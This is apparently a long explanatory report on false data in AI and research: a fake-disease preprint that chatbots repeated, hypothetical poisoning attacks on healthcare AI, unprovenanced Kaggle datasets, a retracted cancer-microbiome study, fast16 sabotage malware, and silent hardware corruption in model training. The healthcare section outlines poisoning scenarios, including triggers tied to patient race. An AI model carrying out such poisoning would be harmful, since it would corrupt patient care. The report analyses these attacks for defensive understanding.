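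### Did the chatbots learn it or look it up?

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show students how web text gets into a model through Common Crawl, but she also notes that chatbots can search the web in real time. The dates are strong evidence that the early answers came from search. Copilot and Gemini described bixonimania within about six weeks of the first blog post, which leaves little time for training, and Copilot was part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The posts therefore probably acted as a poisoned retrieval source, like the Reddit stories about Trump's death.

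The later answers are harder to explain. In March 2026, ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania was probably made up, but a few days later it described the disease as real, Futurism reported. By then a model could have learned the word in training. Chatbots also search the web, but only for some questions, and the companies don't disclose what triggers a search, according to Columbia Journalism Review. ChatGPT may have searched for only one of the two answers, or found different pages each time, or the answers may differ because of randomness in how it generates text.

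Someone could separate the two explanations by turning off web search and putting the same questions to a model trained before March 2024 and one trained later. If only the later model described the disease, training would be the likely source. The published accounts mention no such comparison. They also mention no test with a second invented disease that nobody had written about. That test matters because some of the questions named bixonimania directly, and a chatbot may describe any plausible-sounding condition it is asked about, even if the name was not in its training data or search results.

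The experiment shows that a false claim can pass from a preprint into chatbots' answers and a peer-reviewed article without anyone stopping it, even when the preprint is openly absurd. A serious attacker would leave out the absurd details. But bixonimania was an easy case because search tools had no accurate pages about it to find, while a false claim about vaccines would have to compete with millions of pages. The experiment also didn't measure how often chatbots gave the false diagnosis. A viral claim that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania has no basis. AI Central traced the number to OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives each day.

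### How vulnerable are medical AI systems in use?

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi and colleagues (2026) claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI, usually with a success rate of at least 60%, and that detection commonly takes 6 to 12 months. They reviewed 41 earlier studies and used them to construct eight hypothetical attacks on hospitals, but did not attack any systems themselves.

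In one of these scenarios, an employee adds about 250 altered images to a radiology archive of a million, and the resulting model misses pneumonia in one group of patients. In another, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. AI software that takes notes for doctors writes the false histories into medical records, and the health system later trains its models on them. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that recruiting these people would cost $20,000 to $200,000. They acknowledge that this second attack, which would require no hacking, has no precedent.

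The figure of 100 to 500 samples comes mostly from research outside medicine:

| Claim | Main evidence | Tested on medical systems? |
|---|---|---|
| 250–500 samples compromise language models that write clinical notes | Fine-tuning on general language tasks | No |
| 100–500 samples compromise radiology and pathology models | Mainly standard image collections, including the 2017 stop-sign attack by Gu and colleagues | Partly: they mention some medical images |
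| 200–400 samples compromise vision transformers, a newer type of image model | A paper from 2018, before vision transformers existed | No |
| 150–300 samples compromise scheduling software | Simulated environments | No |
| Detection takes 6 to 12 months | Expert judgement | No |

Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence in each of their eight scenarios and reserve "high" for those with direct support from healthcare studies. They rate none "high", five "medium", meaning the evidence comes from similar work in other fields, and three "low".

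Some of these results probably carry over to healthcare, because a radiology model learns from examples in the same way as a model that recognises road signs, but the exact numbers may not. Alber and colleagues, who did work with medical text, needed 2,000 articles to produce a small increase in harmful output. The number needed varies with the planted behaviour, so no single range can cover all of healthcare.

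There is better evidence that medical AI could single out a group of patients. Abtahi and colleagues cite research in which models recognised patients' race from medical images. An attacker could in principle use such a characteristic as a trigger, and the errors might then look like the unequal treatment that already exists in healthcare. They expect detection to be slow mainly because of this resemblance, and because they believe privacy law discourages hospitals from comparing records across many patients. They describe the law as a practical obstacle rather than a ban, since both US and European rules allow some monitoring for security.

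Their estimate of the delay is 3 to 6 months for scheduling software, 6 to 12 months for the radiology attack, and 3 to 5 years for a system that allocates donated organs. The scenarios are hypothetical, so none of these figures was measured. Accidents such as the VA's coding fault show that long delays are possible. A deliberate attack could take longer to find if the attacker hid it well, or less time if it harmed enough patients for doctors to notice.

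## Medical research built on unreliable datasets

False data can enter medical AI without an attacker. Researchers around the world have trained models on two public datasets of unknown origin, and a well-known cancer study was flawed even though its original data were genuine and well documented. The models did well in tests in both cases.

### Two datasets of unknown origin

Kaggle, a website owned by Google, hosts datasets that users upload for others to build models with. Alexander Gibson, a PhD student at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Australia, was searching the site for data to build clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of a disease. Many of the datasets had no information about their source.

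In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two popular health datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes. Both are tables of supposed patients, with columns such as body mass index and smoking. The team checked them against the nine items on data origin in TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting prediction models. Both scored 0 out of 9, according to QUT (2026). Nothing showed when, where, why or how the data had been collected, but 125 peer-reviewed studies had used them to build prediction models.

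The tables also contain thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*. Hospital records usually have gaps, because doctors don't order every test for every patient, and two patients seldom match on every measurement. Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026) quotes a *Nature* report that such oddities led the team "to suspect that the data could have been fabricated".

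Neither sign is proof. Someone could have deleted the incomplete records from a real dataset before uploading it, and a copying error or heavy rounding could have produced the duplicates. The rows might also come from a simulation that its author never meant to pass off as real. In that case, the deception or mistake began with the first researcher who described the rows as real patients.

Several papers did name a source, but their accounts conflict. Two referred to clinics in Bangladesh, one to clinical volunteers, one to "prestigious healthcare organizations" and another to health records from the consulting firm McKinsey. Adrian Barnett, the statistician who supervises Gibson, told Retraction Watch that most of these authors were "clearly lying".

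### Popularity in place of provenance

When Gibson and Barnett raised their concerns online, an author of one of the papers replied by citing 25 other articles that had used the same data, and called the dataset "a commonly accepted resource for experimental evaluation". The paper was about predicting disease, and a dataset's wide use doesn't show that its rows describe real people. Wide use is a fair reason to choose a dataset for comparing algorithms, since everyone needs to run them on the same data. *Scientific Reports* retracted the paper in April 2026 because its authors could not show where the data came from or that they were accurate.

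Other authors have also used a dataset's popularity as a justification. In *Unlocking stroke prediction*, Sahriar, Mauya and colleagues wrote that they needed no ethical approval because the stroke data are a "well-known secondary dataset". Their data statement links to the stroke data but names a different dataset, on diabetes. In July 2026 researchers defended their preprint's use of the stroke data by arguing that more than 100 articles had used them. They took that figure from the work in which Barnett's team warned against using the data, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*.

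Review articles spread the problem further. Gibson and colleagues found 86 reviews that cited the models. Barnett calls this "a kind of laundering effect", because few readers of a review go back to the data behind each study. For example, *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a systematic review, includes ten studies based on Kaggle data, three on electronic health records and two on disease registries. It describes their data as diverse. If several or all of the ten Kaggle studies used the same table, their agreement is weak evidence, because any fault in that table affects all of the studies that used it.

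The invented disease bixonimania reached a peer-reviewed journal in a similar way, but the stroke and diabetes data have spread much further.

### Film stars in a stroke dataset

A separate Kaggle dataset was supposed to contain photographs of stroke patients, and its description listed 1,024 images of "different patients" for educational use. Barnett found that it included George Clooney, Angelina Jolie, Daniel Craig and Sylvester Stallone as Rambo, several of them more than once. The uploader had collected the photographs "from google images" for an experiment in generating pictures, according to a note that the blogger Smut Clyde (2026) quotes in *Burt! This bloke won’t Kaggle!*.

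Many of the other photographs showed people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that is not caused by stroke. Doctors who see a drooping face need to tell the two conditions apart. A model trained on Bell's palsy photographs labelled "stroke" learns to confuse the two.

In December 2025, *Scientific Reports* nevertheless published a paper that used the images to train a system for detecting strokes in real time. The journal retracted it on 29 June 2026, noting that the images appeared to show identifiable people without any information about ethical oversight or a confirmed diagnosis.

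Barnett told Kaggle that the dataset was scientific nonsense, but Kaggle left it online. Barnett then matched four of the photographs to an old paper in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*. The journal complained about copyright, and by July 2026 Kaggle had removed the dataset. The dataset's page now shows only an error message, so people who already have a copy can't find out there what was wrong with it. At least two other papers published in 2026 used the images.

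### Kaggle's position and the retractions

Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it relies on users to report where their data come from. It called synthetic data "entirely legitimate" for benchmarking and development, but "not as primary evidence for medical research or decision-making". The stroke and diabetes tables did not break its rules, so it kept them. The company also said it was looking for better ways to highlight synthetic data.

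The distinction is sound, and students need practice data. But researchers can respect the distinction only if they know which datasets are synthetic, and these two come with no such information. Kaggle also gives rankings and badges to uploaders of popular datasets, whether or not the data are real. Some papers address the uncertainty openly. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* explains that its 1,000 public records might be real, partly synthetic or wholly synthetic, and uses them only to benchmark methods.

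By 10 July 2026, journals had retracted seven of the 125 articles based on the stroke and diabetes tables, according to QUT. Springer Nature, Elsevier and MDPI have said they are investigating others. The stroke table was still online that month, and researchers were still training models on it. Nobody yet knows how common the problem is, but Barnett's team plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out. The two tables are not a random sample, because Gibson chose them for their wide use and missing provenance.

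### Human DNA counted as bacteria

*Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Poore, Kopylova and colleagues, *Nature*, 2020) used The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of genetic sequences from cancer patients. It reported that most types of cancer have a distinctive mixture of microbes, and that machine-learning classifiers could use this mixture to recognise 32 of 33 cancer types, mostly with an accuracy of 95% to 100%. The study also suggested a blood test, because microbial DNA in blood plasma could be used to tell apart 100 samples from cancer patients and samples from 69 healthy people.

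Other scientists became suspicious because many of the classifiers relied on organisms that nobody had ever found in humans, including some from the ocean and from extreme environments. In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) checked the published data and the original sequences of 1,255 samples from three cancers, and found two errors.

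The first error was in counting microbial reads. A sequencing machine records DNA as short fragments called reads, and in a tumour sample nearly all of them are human. Poore and colleagues kept the reads that had not matched a reference human genome, then used software to compare them with a database of almost 60,000 microbial genomes. But the reads they kept still included, on average, between 1.4 and 3.3 million human reads per sample. Many of the microbial genomes were unfinished drafts, and some included human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. The database did not include the human genome, so the software could only match a remaining human read to a microbe or leave it unmatched.

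For one bladder tumour, the 2020 data listed 327,985 reads from the bacterium *Streptococcus*. Gihawi and colleagues compared the tumour's reads with a database that contained the human genome and, for bacteria, only finished genomes, and they found only one *Streptococcus* read. They then reproduced the error by comparing the reads with *Streptococcus* genomes alone, including drafts. Of the reads that the software labelled *Streptococcus*, 98.1% matched human DNA.

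In *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* (2024), Ge, Lu and colleagues later compared counts for 4,550 samples and found that half of the earlier counts were at least 56 times too high. Their method could still find microbes that really were there. It detected large amounts of human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer, in 50 of 64 cervical tumours.

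### How zeros became a signal

The second error came from normalisation, a calculation meant to remove differences caused only by processing the samples in different laboratories. In the raw data, 17,624 of the 17,625 samples had no reads from *Hepandensovirus*, a virus of shrimp, and the remaining sample had two. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 samples of one adrenal cancer had the same value, 3.078874655. Only 77 samples of other kinds had a value that low.

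A classifier could therefore label a sample adrenal cancer whenever its virus value is 3.078874655 or less. This rule finds 71 of the 79 adrenal cancers (90%) and wrongly flags 77 of the more than 17,500 other samples. About 48% of the flagged samples (71 of 148) are adrenal cancers, although adrenal cancers make up only 0.4% of all samples and none of them contained the virus.

Poore and colleagues had tried to remove contamination, and their strictest filter discarded up to 92.3% of the data. In that filtered dataset, the shrimp virus was the most important feature for recognising adrenal cancer.

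Gihawi and colleagues then ran a more general test, selecting 66 groups of microbes and 12,803 tumour samples for which every raw count was zero. A classifier cannot learn anything from identical zeros. But when the researchers replaced the zeros with the normalised values and ran the original study's code, the classifiers typically recognised 94% of the tumours of a given type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. The classifiers matched or beat the published results for 14 of the 32 cancer types. The normalised values must therefore have contained information about cancer type that did not come from the counts.

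Gihawi and colleagues don't know exactly how the false signal got into the data, but an invented example shows one way it could have happened. Laboratory A sequences 80 adrenal tumours and 20 tumours of other types, and laboratory B sequences 900 tumours, none of them adrenal. Every virus count is zero. The normalisation adjusts each laboratory's data by a different amount, which turns A's zeros into 3.1 and B's into 3.4. A classifier can then find all 80 adrenal tumours, with only 20 false alarms, by looking for 3.1, although it has only learned to recognise which laboratory sequenced the sample.

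### The authors' response

The original team defended its conclusions in Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024), *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They made four main arguments:

- The normalisation software never received the cancer types, and within single sequencing centres the classifiers did equally well on raw and normalised data.
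- Only about 1% of the microbial genomes contained any human DNA, and removing the affected groups made little difference to accuracy.
- The critics found fewer microbial reads mainly because they filtered out human DNA with a more complete human genome, which did not exist in 2020.
- A new analysis of the whole collection, using the critics' own method, still found differences between cancer types.

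The first argument doesn't explain the result with the zeros, and the laboratory example shows that software can leak information about cancer type into its output even when it was never given the cancer type. The comparison with raw data is more relevant, but the raw counts still included human DNA mistaken for bacterial DNA. As for the 1%, Ge and colleagues note that the human sequences in bacterial genomes are often repeated many times in every person's DNA. A single such sequence can produce tens of thousands of false matches.

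The argument about the newer human genome is mostly about whether to blame the 2020 study for not using it. That may be unfair, since the genome came later, but the reads it removes are human regardless of when they are removed.

The new analysis is the strongest argument because it doesn't depend on the old counts, but its results are narrower than the original claims. It could distinguish tumours from normal tissue for some kidney cancers, liver cancer and stomach cancer, but not for lung cancers. Contamination that varies between laboratories or hospitals can also produce differences between cancers. *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, a 2026 review, explains that such contamination can determine the results in tumours and blood, where microbial DNA is scarce, but matters much less in stool samples.

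*Nature* sent the criticisms and the response to expert reviewers and, with the agreement of all the authors, retracted the paper on 26 June 2024. According to the notice, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024), some findings were affected and the corresponding conclusions "are no longer supported". Rob Knight, who led the study, called the retraction warranted but still considers the major conclusions true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*.

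By then the paper had 610 citations and had helped to launch a company, Micronoma. More than a dozen studies had reused its data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin retracted one, which predicted patients' survival and response to drugs, after they reanalysed their data with updated methods and could not reproduce their results (*Retraction Note*). Another journal published an *Expression of Concern* (2024) about a study of adrenal cancer while the researchers redid their analysis.

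### Why testing did not reveal the faults

Testing a model's accuracy on held-out data from the same dataset as its training examples shows whether the model has merely memorised those examples, but it can't show whether the data is correct.

Let A₁ be the share of cases in the source for which the model gives the recorded answer, and A₂ the share of real patients for whom it gives the true answer. A test on held-out data estimates A₁, with a standard error of

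√(A₁ × (1 − A₁) / n)

for n test cases. If A₁ is 95%, the error is about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 test cases and 0.07 with 100,000. The larger test gives a more precise estimate of A₁ but has no effect on the gap between A₁ and A₂, which is what matters to a patient.

For example, suppose someone invents 10,000 patients and records a stroke for everyone whose blood sugar is above 150. A model trained on 8,000 of them learns this rule and gets the other 2,000 right, so its accuracy on the invented data, A₁, is 100%. Now suppose the model is tested on 1,000 real patients. Of the 200 with blood sugar above 150, 10 have a stroke, and of the other 800, 24 do. The model predicts 200 strokes, of which 190 don't happen, and misses 24 of the 34 that do. Its accuracy on the real patients, A₂, is 78.6%, which is worse than the 96.6% for a model that never predicts a stroke.

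Duplicate records weaken the test further. If every record appears twice and the developer holds out a random fifth of the data for testing, about 80% of the test records have an identical copy in the training data. The model can then score well by memorising the training data, a fault that held-out data is meant to expose.

In the cancer study, normalisation gave the training and test samples the same artificial values, much as a poisoned dataset puts false labels in both.

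Another possible case came to light in November 2026. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) says that more than a dozen papers since 2023 have reported that models can predict blood type from fingerprints, but that these papers seem to rely on fingerprint images that never included the owners' blood types. If so, the blood type labels must have come from somewhere else, and a model could match them perfectly without predicting anyone's real blood type.

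The checks that exposed these faults all used information from outside the dataset. Gibson asked where the tables came from, and Barnett traced photographs through a reverse image search. Gihawi and colleagues knew that a shrimp virus should not appear in an adrenal tumour, and they compared the counts with a better database. Their test with zeros was a negative control, in which researchers run a method on data that can't contain an answer, so any answer it finds shows that the method is at fault.

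Testing the model on patients from another hospital would also catch many bad datasets, including the invented one about blood sugar. But the second dataset must not share the first one's source of error. A new set of tumours would have shown the same false bacteria if researchers had compared them with the same contaminated genomes. Even when all the data are good, one successful outside test doesn't show that a model will work in other places or in later years, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time, as Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023).

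### Unverified, false or harmful

Whether data are unverified, whether they are false and whether they have harmed patients are separate questions, and the evidence differs between the cases.

| Data | Is the origin known? | Are the data false? | Reported harm to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke and diabetes tables | No | Suspected, not proved | None |
| Stroke photographs | Partly: the uploader took them from the web | Yes, for many of the images | None |
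| Microbe counts in cancer | Yes | Yes, mostly far too high | None |

The stated reason for retracting papers based on the stroke and diabetes tables is that nobody can confirm the "provenance and validity" of the data, which falls short of calling the data fabricated. That is enough for a retraction, because readers of a medical study are entitled to know that its patients exist. In the cancer case, by contrast, the original sequences had a clear origin and later processing introduced the false numbers, so a record of who collected the data would not have prevented the error.

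Evidence that anyone used the models on patients is limited. Gibson and colleagues found signs of clinical use for three models. Retraction Watch describes one paper announcing a model's use at a hospital in Indonesia, another claiming that a model had diagnosed a stroke, and a third whose authors said they were deploying theirs in a local heart clinic. These reports come from the authors themselves, and some papers in this group gave doubtful accounts of their data. A medical device patent held by the California Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California cites one of the models, but the citation does not show that the device uses it.

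These models may be used more widely. Developers built another 11 models into computer or phone tools, and two stroke-risk calculators were still publicly available when The Medical Republic published *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* (2026). Two-thirds of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations, though no policy document cited any of the models.

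A bad risk score could lead a doctor to withhold treatment that a patient needs or give treatment that the patient doesn't need. No published account identifies a patient to whom this happened. Such a case would be hard to recognise because a stroke in someone with a low score looks like bad luck. Detecting the problem would require comparing many patients' scores with their later outcomes, and nobody appears to have done this for these models.

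## Sabotaged and faulty calculations in research computing

In the cancer study, a flawed method turned good genetic sequences into false counts. A calculation can also go wrong when the data and method are both sound, because sabotage or a defective processor can make the computer return wrong numbers.

### How fast16 altered simulations

In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne described fast16, malicious software from 2005 that changed the results of engineering simulations. Neither fast16 nor the programs it attacked used AI. It was deliberate data corruption but not data poisoning, since no model learned from the false numbers. Years later, the researchers used AI to work out what the code did, according to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests, Likely in Iran*.

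The name fast16 became public in 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One file listed software that NSA operators might come across on a computer they had broken into, and the note beside fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". That October someone uploaded a copy of fast16 to VirusTotal, a site that runs suspicious files through many antivirus programs, and almost none of them flagged it.

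SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) explains how fast16 worked. Once installed, fast16 checked each program that Windows loaded. If the program had been built with Intel's software tools, fast16 compared its code with 101 rules, most of them short patterns of instructions. When it found a match, fast16 could change the program's instructions in memory, including some that did arithmetic.

SentinelLABS searched a large collection of software from the period for programs that fitted the patterns. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns, and the strongest matches were three engineering packages: LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions, PKPM, which analyses building structures, and MOHID, which models water. In May, *Fast16*, an analysis by the Broadcom-owned security company Symantec, confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and added a similar program, AUTODYN, but did not confirm PKPM or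 MOHID.

Symantec also found that fast16 altered results only in certain simulations of high explosives, and mostly once the simulated material passed a density that uranium reaches only when an implosion compresses it. This is strong evidence that the target was research on nuclear weapons.

SentinelLABS had described the errors as small but systematic. Symantec's figures show that they could also become large. In one of the three methods of tampering, the stress in the material (here, in effect, its pressure) was correct up to the threshold density, then fell in a straight line to 1% of its true value at twice that density. At a density 5% above the threshold, the program would therefore report

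1 − 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 0.95, or 95% of the true stress

and at 20% above it, about 80%. Another method cut some values to a tenth. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zero Day that engineers would probably not have found a drop of 1% to 5% unusual.

An engineer who became suspicious and repeated the simulation on another computer would probably have got the same wrong answer, because fast16 copied itself to other Windows machines on the same network. It did not spread beyond the local network, and it would not install itself if it found any of 18 security products.

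### Its makers, its target and its effects

The published code does not identify who wrote fast16. The leaked list shows that the NSA knew of it, and the note suggests that the agency regarded it as friendly. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls it "almost certainly state-sponsored, probably US in origin". That judgement is reasonable, but the NSA could have written the same note about an ally's software.

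The code doesn't mention Iran either. Albright infers that Iran was the target from the date, the focus on uranium and the inside knowledge the attack required, but cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. Academic publications show that people in Iran were using both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN at the time. However, US intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, two years before the date on the code. Israeli and German agencies believed that the work had resumed in 2005. Zero Day places fast16 in the same campaign as Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges and was in development at about the same time.

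The effects of fast16 are the least certain part of the case. No victim has come forward, and Symantec writes that the users' reaction "remains unclear". Its main clue is that fast16 had separate rules for up to ten versions of the simulation programs, and that its makers added rules for an older version after adding rules for a newer one. Engineers may have gone back to the older version because the newer one gave strange results, or two teams may have been using different versions.

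It is unclear whether the false results made designs look better or worse than they were. Albright thinks the engineers saw too little pressure and concluded that a working design had failed, which would have wasted their time. But in Symantec's test, the altered program showed the material compressing more than it should, which might have made a poor design look good. Before Symantec published, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) had guessed that the aim was to make some material seem stronger than it was, but admitted that it had no solid evidence even that LS-DYNA was the target. SentinelLABS raised the possibility of catastrophic damage to real equipment, but Albright doubts that the false numbers ever affected any equipment.

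### Processors that return wrong results

In silent data corruption, hardware produces a wrong result without an error signal, and the program continues to use it. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a defective graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI training. The correct answer to a test calculation was 405,760, but the chip returned 405,613.25. The error is less than 0.04%, and nobody would notice it in a calculation with an unknown answer.

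Computer memory usually has error-correcting codes that detect changed data, but much of the circuitry that does arithmetic has no such protection. Engineers long associated silent, or undetected, errors with radiation, which can disturb any chip at random. Facebook began investigating in 2018, and *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reported that some processors also produce errors repeatedly because they are defective. The company had found hundreds of these processors among hundreds of thousands of machines, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

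Google's figures are similar. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 1,000 in every million of its chips silently corrupt data, ranging from 318 to 1,857 across 11 hardware platforms. They consider these numbers a lower bound because tests miss some defects. The median defective processor gave about one wrong output every seven weeks of checking (820,000 per billion hours). On one widely used platform, testing before deployment caught only 12% of the machines with defective chips.

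A processor can also become defective with age. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from the data centres of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. About a quarter of the faults the company confirmed appeared in testing before use, but 40% appeared only after around a year. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, because a chip may fail only on particular data. When engineers reran the work that had exposed the faults, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time and others extremely rarely.

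### Effects on training large models

Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for months. At Google's rate, a group of 16,000 chips would include about 16 that corrupt data, unless someone had removed them. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta could count only the corruption it noticed.

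Ma and colleagues measured how faulty hardware affects model training. They obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests, and trained identical models on each of them and on a healthy machine. They fixed the order of every operation, so any difference in the results had to come from the hardware. In the worst case, the calculated changes to the weights were off by 5.1% of their true size. During pretraining, the average error on the training data looked almost the same on faulty and healthy machines, but the models' weights steadily diverged.

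A faulty machine can change a model's weights without making the model worse. When the team fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on multiple-choice questions, most of the faulty machines produced versions that scored about as well as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed from the healthy version's no more than if the training examples had been reordered. But one version scored zero on a set of questions where the healthy one scored 91%, because its training error had jumped shortly before the end of training. On two other machines, the error jumped earlier and the model recovered.

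At ByteDance, finding the cause of a training failure was harder than noticing it. Engineers restarted one training run ten times from the same saved copy. The error jumped in runs 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 and 9, but not always at the same step, and runs 3 and 4 went normally. A programming mistake would usually cause a failure at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware and eventually found a defective GPU. In other cases they spent days or weeks looking for software bugs that did not exist. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of AI models, describes a defective machine that had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier training runs.

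A large jump in the error is also a poor guide to lasting damage. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted 100,000 numbers in 1% of the training steps of two small language models. Corrupting most parts of the calculation that produces the model's output made the error rise sharply and then fade as training continued. Corrupting the part that determines which words the model relates to each other caused a smaller rise but more lasting damage. The faults were simulated by flipping four randomly chosen bits (binary digits) in each number, and real defects may behave differently. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a detailed simulation of a GPU's circuits, found that single-bit flips, the simplest fault to simulate, make up a minority of errors.

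### Wrong numbers in an AI research assistant

Yi and colleagues studied what happens when a finished AI system uses a tool that runs on a faulty chip. They recorded wrong values from defective GPUs and gave them to AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) running on healthy hardware. The agents had to search scientific papers and decide whether the evidence supported a claim. The team picked 27 cases in which the wrong values had changed the top ten search results, and repeated each in eight batches with two models. In seven combinations of model and case, the agent cited different evidence in every batch but reached the same verdict, so a reader who checked only the verdict would have missed the change.

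The team had chosen these cases because the search results had changed. In a set chosen without regard to whether the results had changed, the faulty values made no more difference than repeating the same request on correct values. Most silent errors of this kind may therefore have no effect on an agent's conclusions.

In a second experiment, the agent chose which compounds to test for a dangerous side effect on the heart. Faulty values changed 39 of its decisions. Replacing the faulty file with a correct one afterwards fixed none of them, because the wrong numbers remained in the agent's working history. All 39 returned to normal when the researchers restored the agent to its state before it read the file and then gave it correct values. The agent never acted on the wrong decisions, so no compound went untested because of them.

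### Why a second run may not help

The obvious way to catch a wrong calculation is to repeat it. Suppose a check misses 10% of errors, and a second check also misses 10%. If the two fail independently, the share of errors that both miss is

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%

so of 1,000 errors, ten get through. If both checks have the same fault and therefore miss the same errors, 100 get through, and the second check has added nothing. Many real cases lie in between. If 50 of the 100 errors that each check misses are due to a shared fault and the rest are independent, about 53 get through. Adding more checks with that fault can never bring the number below 50.

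Whether a second run is an independent check on the first depends on the kind of fault. *SiliFuzz* (2021), which describes a system for testing processors, distinguishes an electrical defect in one or a few chips from a design bug in every chip of the same model. Comparing results from two chips of the same model can reveal an electrical defect but not a design bug, because both chips have the bug.

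| Where the second run takes place | Random hardware error | Defect in one chip | Design bug in a chip model | fast16 throughout the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same computer | Detected | Sometimes detected | Missed | Missed |
| Another computer of the same model, same network | Detected | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| A computer with a different chip model, same network | Detected | Detected | Detected | Missed |
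| A computer with a different chip model, separate clean network | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected |

None of these would reveal a mistake in the simulation program itself. Finding one requires a different program, a calculation by hand or a physical experiment. But on an infected network, even switching from LS-DYNA to AUTODYN would not have helped, because fast16 altered both. An expert might still have noticed something wrong without a second computer. Symantec points out that fast16 changed only some output values, which could leave them inconsistent with others that depend on them.

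Duplicating every calculation doubles the computing required, so operators of large systems look for checks that need less. When ByteDance suspects a fault, it divides the machines into two groups, gives both the same data and compares short codes calculated from their results, which adds about 3% to the running time. Xia and colleagues repeat only the part of the calculation where errors last longest and monitor the rest, with an overhead of 1.65% to 6.76%. They assume that a fault will not affect both runs in the same way. That is reasonable for a random error, but a defective chip might produce the same error twice. Ma and colleagues suggest using a spare machine to repeat a different machine's work at each step. With 1,000 machines, it would check each one only once every 1,000 steps.

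Making two runs more independent can make them harder to compare precisely. Healthy computers of different types can give slightly different answers because they round numbers differently or add them in a different order. ByteDance can require an exact match because its two groups use the same software and perform every operation in the same order, but this also means they share any design bug. A laboratory that uses a different type of computer has to accept small differences, so it can miss a small error. Just above its threshold, fast16 would have produced an error of 5%, which is usually far larger than rounding differences, so a comparison with a clean computer would probably have exposed it.

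## False data in power grids and other critical infrastructure

An engineer who doubted a simulation that fast16 had altered could have repeated it on a clean computer before building anything. The operators of a waterworks or a power grid have less time to check, because their equipment acts on new measurements every few seconds. They also can't see most of what they control, which may be underground, inside a sealed vessel or in another town.

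### How readings reach operators and controllers

In a typical waterworks, a sensor measures the level in a tank and sends it to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs a stored program to switch pumps and valves. A supervisory system called SCADA collects the readings from many PLCs. Operators view this system through a screen called the human-machine interface (HMI), according to a fact sheet by the US environmental and cybersecurity agencies on HMIs that anyone can reach from the internet (EPA and CISA, 2024).

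Suppose the PLC starts a pump when the level falls to 2 metres and stops it at 4 metres, and the tank is 5 metres deep. The effect of tampering depends on where the false value enters:

- If an intruder changes only the number on the screen, the PLC still controls the pump correctly. The harm comes if an operator acts on the false number, or fails to act on a real problem that it hides.
- If an intruder makes the sensor's signal read 3 metres permanently while the pump is running, the PLC never stops the pump. The tank overflows, and the screen still shows 3 metres.
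- If an intruder rewrites the PLC's program so that the pump stops at 6 metres, the tank also overflows, but the screen shows the true level. An operator can notice this unless the intruder has also falsified the display and switched off the alarm.

A float switch that cuts power to the pump when the tank is nearly full would prevent the overflow in all these cases, provided it doesn't depend on the PLC.

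### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, tampered with equipment and falsified its readings. According to the security researcher Ralph Langner, one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop to the control room while it closed valves to raise the pressure in the centrifuges. A later version damaged centrifuges by changing their speed.

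Like fast16, Stuxnet was data corruption, not data poisoning. It remains the best-documented case of false readings hiding physical damage. The attack required inside knowledge of one plant and a way into computers with no internet connection, but many of the systems that intruders reached in 2025 and 2026 were much easier to enter.

### Altered readings in 2025 and 2026

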